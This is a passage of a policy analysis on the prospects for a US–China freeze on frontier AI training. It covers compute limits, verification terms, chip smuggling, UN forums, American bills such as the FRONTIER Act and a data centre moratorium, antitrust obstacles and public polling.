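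Chinese scholars were nonetheless fairly hopeful about the overall relationship. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University says Trump's losses in the midterm elections had not changed his basic approach to China. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, wants the two governments to manage the chip dispute before it does more damage. Global Times is a state newspaper, so it is unlikely to print harsh criticism of a summit that Xi hosted.

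Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. This is the institute's own judgement, and it quotes no Chinese refusal. It also argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. That overlooks a possible benefit to the United States, since a treaty could stop Chinese developers from training dangerous models and American law cannot. Bessent calls Chinese models dangerous, but he thinks the best defence is for American companies to stay at the frontier.

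### Who loses depends on the limit

The size of the training limit would affect the two countries very differently. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the American model Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶. If the limit were 10²⁶, DeepSeek could carry out a run 25 times larger than the one for R1, while SpaceXAI could not repeat the one for Grok 4. The United States would gradually lose its lead. A limit of 10²⁴ would stop both companies from training models of the size they already have, and China would stay behind for as long as the freeze lasted. (Newer Chinese models have probably used more computing than R1, which would narrow the gap but leave the problem in place.)

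The United States could lose its lead in training without falling behind China, because if inspections worked, Chinese developers would have to stop at the same limit as American ones. American companies would also keep more computing power than Chinese ones for running their models. According to the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. The United States could therefore still run several times as much AI as China. That should reassure American officials, but it would give Chinese officials another reason to refuse.

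The leader will often be harder to persuade than the follower. Suppose a government values winning the AI race at 1 and both losing and a catastrophe at 0. If it thinks a race would end in catastrophe with probability r, and that it would otherwise win with probability q, racing is worth q(1 − r), and a freeze has to be worth more than that for the government to prefer it. The table assumes that Washington puts its chance of winning at 90 percent and Beijing puts its own at 30 percent. The two add up to more than 100 percent because rivals are often overconfident.

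| Believed risk of catastrophe | What a freeze must be worth to Washington | What a freeze must be worth to Beijing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percent | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 20 percent | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 50 percent | 0.45 | 0.15 |

If Washington considers the risk small, it would have to value a freeze almost as much as victory to agree to one. Beijing's threshold is much lower, at 0.29, but a freeze that left China permanently behind might not be worth even that. Fear of a catastrophe makes the most difference to the country in the lead, so the new dialogue could help by giving each government better evidence about the risks, even if it never discussed a freeze.

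Mahmood is pessimistic because, he argues, rivals have regulated strategically critical weapons only when they were roughly equal or when the weaker one concluded that it could not win. But the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that a leader can give up its advantage. Britain had the world's largest navy and accepted equality with the United States, which could afford to outbuild it. Japan accepted a limit of three large warships for every five American ones. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications at many of their Pacific bases.

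The naval treaty suggests that governments can exchange different kinds of concessions, and that a leading country may accept a limit if it expects to lose its lead anyway. Bessent expects the United States to keep its lead, because he thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. The treaty also suggests that the weaker side may not stay satisfied, since Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

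### What each side could offer

Reciprocal terms could reduce most of these fears, but some would make another fear worse.

| Fear | Possible term | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States loses its lead | A limit below what both countries have already trained | It needs close inspection and leaves China behind |
| China is frozen behind | Access to American models and rented computing | Washington could withdraw both |
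| Inspectors learn secrets | Checks on chips, cables and power, without access to code or weights | Military sites might still refuse |
| Declaring smuggled chips leads to punishment | An amnesty for chips declared by a set date | It rewards smuggling |
| A rival uses the talks to gain time | Short steps that either side can stop | Either side could stop because of an unrelated dispute |

The hardest conflict is between preserving the US lead and protecting secrets. A low limit on training would protect that lead but require close inspection. Raising the limit would expose fewer secrets but let China catch up. Limiting communication between groups of chips is the best compromise, because inspectors would not have to read any code. If Chatham House is right about China, negotiators would probably also have to drop the draft agreement's provision for inspecting the code and data of medium-sized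 training runs.

Smuggled chips are a less obvious obstacle. Mahmood writes that smuggled and remotely accessed American chips provide most of China's computing power. If so, an accurate Chinese register would reveal large-scale breaches of American law, and the owners would have a strong reason to leave chips off it. Washington would have to choose between punishing past smuggling and locating the chips, and locating them matters much more for a freeze.

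In late 2026, Congress was negotiating over three export-control bills, one of which would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The tracking would produce some of the records that a treaty needs, but Beijing might be reluctant to accept a system that Washington had designed to keep chips out of China.

American negotiators might offer China chips in exchange for inspections. Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence, but that China has ordered few of them while it develops its own. A useful offer would probably have to include newer Blackwell chips, which Trump has suggested selling to China in two or three years. This would be risky because China could keep the chips if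 the agreement collapsed. In Gan's model, cooperation never holds when the follower has as much computing power as the leader.

Rented computing would be safer. American cloud providers could give Chinese companies access to large numbers of chips in inspected data centres, for permitted work only, and cut them off if China broke the agreement. Chinese companies would get more computing without gaining hardware for a breakout. But they would have to trust an American provider with their data, and Beijing would worry that Washington might end the access over a dispute about trade or Taiwan. Jointly inspected data centres in a third country would partly address these concerns. The November rule, however, restricted Chinese access to such data centres.

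The governments could test these terms on a small scale before discussing a freeze. For example, each could register the chips in one large data centre and let the other's inspectors count them and check the wiring, without access to code. If China's centre passed, Washington could license an agreed amount of rented computing for a year. The test would show whether the governments can agree on a chip count, but it would show little about their willingness to slow AI development, because neither would have to.

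The two governments may prefer to build trust on easier subjects first, such as farm trade, according to George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Farm trade has moved faster. A trade board that the two leaders set up after their May summit held its first meeting in November.

### What other countries can do

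Other governments can press the United States and China, but their main forum has little authority. All 193 UN members met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building their own AI capacity as the first priority, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues.

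That ranking is a problem for supporters of a freeze. Many governments worry more about missing out on AI than about other countries building too much of it. Chatham House finds the same anxiety among middle powers and thinks it has made them less willing to support strict rules. A freeze that gave these governments access to permitted models, as Scher and colleagues propose, would suit them better than one that only imposed restrictions.

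The UN's 40-member scientific panel warned in its first report, presented in Geneva, that by the time the evidence of danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Its co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work. The panel could still help with a freeze by giving both governments a common account of the risks, written by neither of them.

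The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is more definite, urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Governments would choose the limits, which could in principle include a cap on the size of training runs. The deadline now looks unrealistic because the UN dialogue does not meet again until May 2027, the last session its present mandate covers.

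Talks about autonomous weapons show how slowly a large forum can move. Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed them since 2014. On 21 November 2026, its 128 members agreed to work toward an accord by 2028, but left open whether it will have legal force. Nearly 100 countries had pushed for a binding treaty, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

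If the training compute of frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run in 2028 will use about 25 times as much compute as the largest today. A freeze that took two years to negotiate would therefore either set a much higher limit than one adopted now or require developers to return to much smaller runs.

Countries frustrated by a consensus requirement can negotiate elsewhere. When the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a separate treaty, and 122 of them signed it the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The landmine ban has still done a great deal of good, since each country that gives up its mines makes some people safer, but a training freeze without the United States and China would leave almost all frontier development untouched. It makes more sense for those two to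 negotiate first and for other countries to join later.

A few countries have much more influence because they supply the chip industry. The Netherlands could stop exporting ASML's lithography machines, Germany could stop exporting the mirrors inside them, and South Korea could restrict high-bandwidth memory. Together they could slow the growth of computing power in both the United States and China.

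For now, the United States is organising many of these suppliers to promote growth. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Germany and the Netherlands joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The initiative is also planning a pilot in Panama's ports to record where shipments of chips and other AI hardware come from. The pilot is meant to speed up deliveries, but similar records could later help inspectors trace new chips.

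If the suppliers changed their minds, they could impose a condition that the United States and China have not been able to agree on, such as registration of every new AI chip. Doing so would cost them sales and probably bring retaliation, especially from the United States, on which most of them depend for defence. A condition on new chips would also not cover the roughly 20 million AI chips already in use.

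## Who at home would have to support a freeze?

Even if Beijing were willing, an American president would need support at home for a freeze. A treaty needs the votes of 67 senators. A law needs majorities in both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Most frontier developers are American, so much of the cost would fall on American companies and their investors, while the whole world would share the benefit. Those companies and investors would probably organise better than the people who benefit, because each of them would have much more at stake.

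### What companies would lose and what they would keep

Developers would still have products to sell during a freeze, because customers pay to use models that are already trained. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September 2026. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Most of that income would continue at the start of a freeze.

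The bigger loss would be in the companies' valuations. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, or 20 times its revenue. Investors pay that much because they expect fast growth. If a freeze held revenue at $70 billion, and investors valued a company that had stopped growing at five times its revenue, OpenAI would be worth $350 billion, three quarters less. The real loss could be smaller, because businesses would probably keep finding new uses for existing models.

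According to Fudan University, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a share listing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before it called in June for an option to pause. A company that is about to sell shares has a strong reason to avoid a halt of unknown length.

A freeze would save developers some money. If it also stopped experiments, OpenAI could serve customers with the half of its computing that goes to research and development, roughly doubling its capacity to serve them without renting more.

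That saving would be a loss for the companies that supply the computing. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. Fortune reported that data centres accounted for $89 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to 26 July. Inference would still need chips, and the hardwired pause would require new ones to replace the existing stock. But lenders and shareholders have invested in the expectation that demand will grow steeply, and a freeze would make that growth much less certain.

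A freeze would hurt some developers more than others. Under a limit near the present frontier, trailing companies could catch up with the leaders and compete on price. A very low limit would protect the owners of the best existing models from new competitors, so a leading developer that expected a freeze might prefer a strict one. A start-up with no frontier model would have good reason to oppose a strict freeze.

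Companies and investors also spend money on politics. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules and began with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that wants AI regulation, which would be much less restrictive than a freeze.

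Nvidia has President Trump's support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during a security scandal, and that the company reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board directly. The scandal strengthened support in both parties for tighter controls on chip exports. Members of Congress may therefore vote for the closer chip tracking that a freeze would need, even if they don't want a freeze.

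### Security agencies, workers and neighbours

American security agencies have reason to want a freeze, because it would keep more capable hacking tools away from rivals, but also reason to resist one, because it would deny them the next model. The administration can already act against a developer without a treaty, as its June order against Anthropic showed. It had also banned the company from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Officials with that much power over American companies may see little to gain from a treaty that would also admit Chinese inspectors.

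Workers who fear losing their jobs have some reason to support a training freeze, but it would only partly help them. Employers could keep automating work with existing models, and would have years to learn to use them better. A worker whose job a current model can do would gain more from limits on how employers use AI, or from a share of the profits.

A freeze would also do little for communities near data centres if the chips moved from training to serving customers. These communities object to higher electricity prices, pollution and heavy water use, and serving customers causes all of these too. A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026).

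Their opposition has political force. Anger about power prices helped Democrats win elections in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025, and data centres became a major issue in the 2026 midterms. On 17 November, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). A halt to construction would be visible to these voters and would not require an agreement with China.

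### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a bill for such a moratorium on 25 March. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, describes it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre, but it would not limit training in existing ones.

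The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI. It forbids upgrades, which might prevent owners from replacing old chips with faster ones. The moratorium would therefore gradually slow the growth of training without stopping it.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Among other things, the laws would have to ensure that:

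- federal officials review and approve AI products before release
- policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the wealth
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment
- affected communities can approve or reject each project
- projects receive no government subsidy and create union jobs.

This exit condition is unusually demanding, and most of it has little to do with whether AI is safe. Even if the alignment problem were solved, the moratorium would have to stay in place if Congress could not agree on labour policy.

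The bill would also forbid exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. At first the ban would cover nearly every country, since the United States itself would not yet have passed such laws. American companies could keep training on the chips they had, while other countries lost access to new American ones. Chinese officials would probably see the ban as another attempt to contain China, and it would not stop China from making its own chips.

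Even so, the bill would create some tools that a freeze could use. The energy secretary would publish a report on every AI data centre each quarter, and could issue subpoenas and send inspectors. The reports would cover electricity, water, noise, wages and much else. They would not have to include the number of chips or what the chips are calculating, although inspectors could estimate the number of chips from the electricity use.

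According to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee in March, and a House version followed on 24 June. Neither had moved further by the end of August. By the time Sanders announced the bill, most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea of a moratorium. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, said he refused to help hand the lead in AI to China.

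### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The main bill on AI safety, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count along with the original run, so a developer could not avoid the rules by improving a model in small steps. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and be audited yearly. The very largest would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards continuously.

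The bill's most useful provision for supporters of a freeze is the emergency order. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent risk of catastrophe, on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The secretary could renew the final order only with a new finding.

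An order could stop a training run, but only for a particular model. To halt the whole frontier, the secretary would have to make a separate case for each model, and could not act just because the next generation might be dangerous. The bill also treats safeguards as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard is unlikely to reassure supporters of a freeze, because someone who expected AI to cure most diseases could accept a substantial risk under it.

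A less obvious weakness is that officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If training efficiency improves threefold in a year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 3.3 × 10²⁵, and so avoid the act. The fines may also be too small. The maximum for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day for each violation, while a developer with revenue of $70 billion a year takes in about $192 million a day. However, wilful defiance would also be a crime, and executives would probably fear prosecution more than the fines.

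Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would make it harder to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety, noted that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of not stopping the model.

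Under the proposal, evaluators could certify themselves and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. He also called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier companies had done. Hashim considers its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the part that would override state laws.

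| Proposal | What it would restrict | Could it stop a training run? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data center moratorium | Building, upgrading and some chip exports | Not if existing chips were enough | Referred to committees in both houses |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety practices, and models that pose an imminent risk | Yes, one model at a time, under temporary orders | Referred to a House committee; under revision |
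| Anthropic's draft | Much the same, through a court | Only if a judge agreed to suspend the model | Draft for lawmakers; under revision |

None of these would be a global freeze, because none caps training or binds a foreign government to a cap. Progress has also been slow. Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined package (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

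Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a more radical change. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems running on it, but not both, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Google, which owns both, would have to split. That would make a freeze easier to check, because every developer would rent its computing infrastructure from a separate company. Google and its shareholders would also join the plan's opponents.

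### Why companies cannot simply agree to stop

A freeze agreed privately among AI companies could violate American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised one another not to train larger models for a year, a court could treat that as an agreement among competitors to hold back better products.

A good motive might not protect AI companies that agreed to a freeze from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting guilt. That case is a closer precedent because the alleged offence was an agreement to develop a technology slowly,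 although the delay there harmed the public.

The Justice Department could say it did not intend to prosecute, but that would not stop customers from suing for three times their losses, or European regulators from opening their own case. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The president might also use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they join certain government-sponsored agreements. Congress wrote that law mainly to help industry produce what national defence requires, so using it to slow an industry would invite a legal challenge.

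Antitrust law still lets each company pause on its own, or in response to a rival's pause, as long as they have no agreement. Companies can also lobby together for a mandatory freeze, and if Congress passed one, they would only be obeying the law by stopping. Antitrust therefore helps explain why developers haven't stopped together, but not why governments haven't required them to.

The fear of losing ground to competitors matters more, and an antitrust waiver would not remove it. Rodriguez (2026) notes in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

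### What the polls ask

According to Rodriguez, two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. People who believe that may want very different things, such as better tests, safer products for children or an end to data centres in their county. Four polls show how much people's answers depend on the question asked.

In April 2023 YouGov asked whether people would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", after telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one. In 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Later that year the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter, asked about superhuman AI. In November 2026 NBC asked midterm voters about AI and data centres together.

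| Poll | Sample | Position or answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, April 2023 | About 20,800 US adults | Support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69 percent |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | About 3,100 US adults | Keep safety rules even if development is slower | 80 percent |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Do not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64 percent |
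| NBC, November 2026 | Midterm voters | AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate | More than half |

YouGov's result is the best evidence of support for a halt, but its question mentioned only experts who favoured a halt and limited the halt to a short period. The Future of Life Institute's question comes closer to the aim of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but it concerns a system that does not exist, and someone could agree with the statement while opposing a limit on next year's models. Gallup's question mentioned a downside, slower development, but asked about rules rather than a halt.

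None of the four polls included a question about the kind of freeze governments would have to enact, with Chinese inspectors in American data centres and no fixed end date. Opponents of a real proposal would also warn voters that it could reduce their retirement savings, many of which are invested in chip and cloud companies. Support would probably fall, but measuring by how much would require a new poll.

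The NBC poll is the only one that measures votes. It combines AI with data centres, so it may reflect concern about electricity bills as much as fear of superintelligence. Supporting a policy is also much easier than changing one's vote over it. If 69 percent of voters backed a pause but only one in ten of those supporters would switch parties over it, about 7 percent of voters would switch. That could decide close elections, but only where one candidate supported a pause and the other opposed it.

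The midterms gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Under the usual Senate rules a bill needs 60 votes to proceed, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. If Trump vetoed a freeze, Democrats would need 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives to override him, even if they all voted together. Fetterman's position suggests that they would not. The new leadership has not settled who would handle the subject, since some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

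### Has pacing taken the place of a freeze?

A freeze had very little political support even before pacing became popular in 2026. Governments ignored the 2023 letter for three years, although YouGov found broad public support for the pause it requested. Pacing may give politicians an easier way to respond to public worry without stopping an industry, but the timing suggests that this isn't the main reason a freeze lacks support. Trump has since rejected a slowdown as well, so pacing has hardly been an easy alternative in Washington.

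The explanation may become more accurate in 2027. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. Lawmakers who want a quick success will probably start with those measures. If a bill passed, it could help develop the inspectors and records that a freeze would need, or Congress could conclude that it had dealt with the problem.

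For Democrats, the data centre moratorium is probably a stronger competitor to a freeze. It sounds like a halt to AI, it has an organised movement behind it, and members of Congress can explain it by pointing to electricity bills. Someone who wants to stop dangerous training might support it as a first step, but the companies could keep training while Congress debated utility prices.

### Company support and regulatory capture

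The other explanation is that company support makes restraint look self-serving. The Fudan scholars pointed to the timing of Anthropic's share filing, and many people would find a warning more convincing from someone with no financial stake.

Yet the objections to stopping are older than the companies' appeals of 2026. Fetterman gave his reason, competition with China, more than two months before Anthropic's June proposal. The sponsors of the data centre bill even used company leaders' statements to support it. Its findings include a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused. Company support can make people more likely to believe in the danger but less likely to trust the remedy the companies prefer. The companies have also mostly asked for pacing or for the option of a pause, so their support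 can't have done much to discredit a freeze that they never proposed.

Suspicion about motives leads to the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. There is good evidence that AI companies influence legislation. Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum, a news service, says that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape AI laws in New York and Illinois, and that a federal bill modelled on those laws would meet less resistance from the companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a related pattern in the states, where stricter bills failed and modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

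Existing laws fit poorly with the usual version of the charge, which is that large companies want expensive rules to keep small ones out. California's requirement to publish a safety framework applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act applies its toughest duties only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Weak rules are a more plausible sign of capture. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law, but its October draft would have overridden state laws with a federal law that critics considered weak.

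Companies do not always get the laws they want. Technology companies wanted a single national standard, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A company may also gain from a rule and still be right about the danger. Investors who call the danger exaggerated have money at stake too, so the evidence has to come from tests and incidents that outsiders can examine.

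Capture is a more serious objection to an actual freeze. The proposers of the hardwired pause acknowledge that the owners of the permitted models could become monopolists. These owners could raise prices for years and might then oppose lifting the freeze, whatever researchers had learned about safety. Legislators could reduce this danger by capping prices, requiring the owners to license their models to competitors, or taxing the extra profits. Each measure would make a freeze easier to defend to the public, but less attractive to the few companies that might otherwise accept it.
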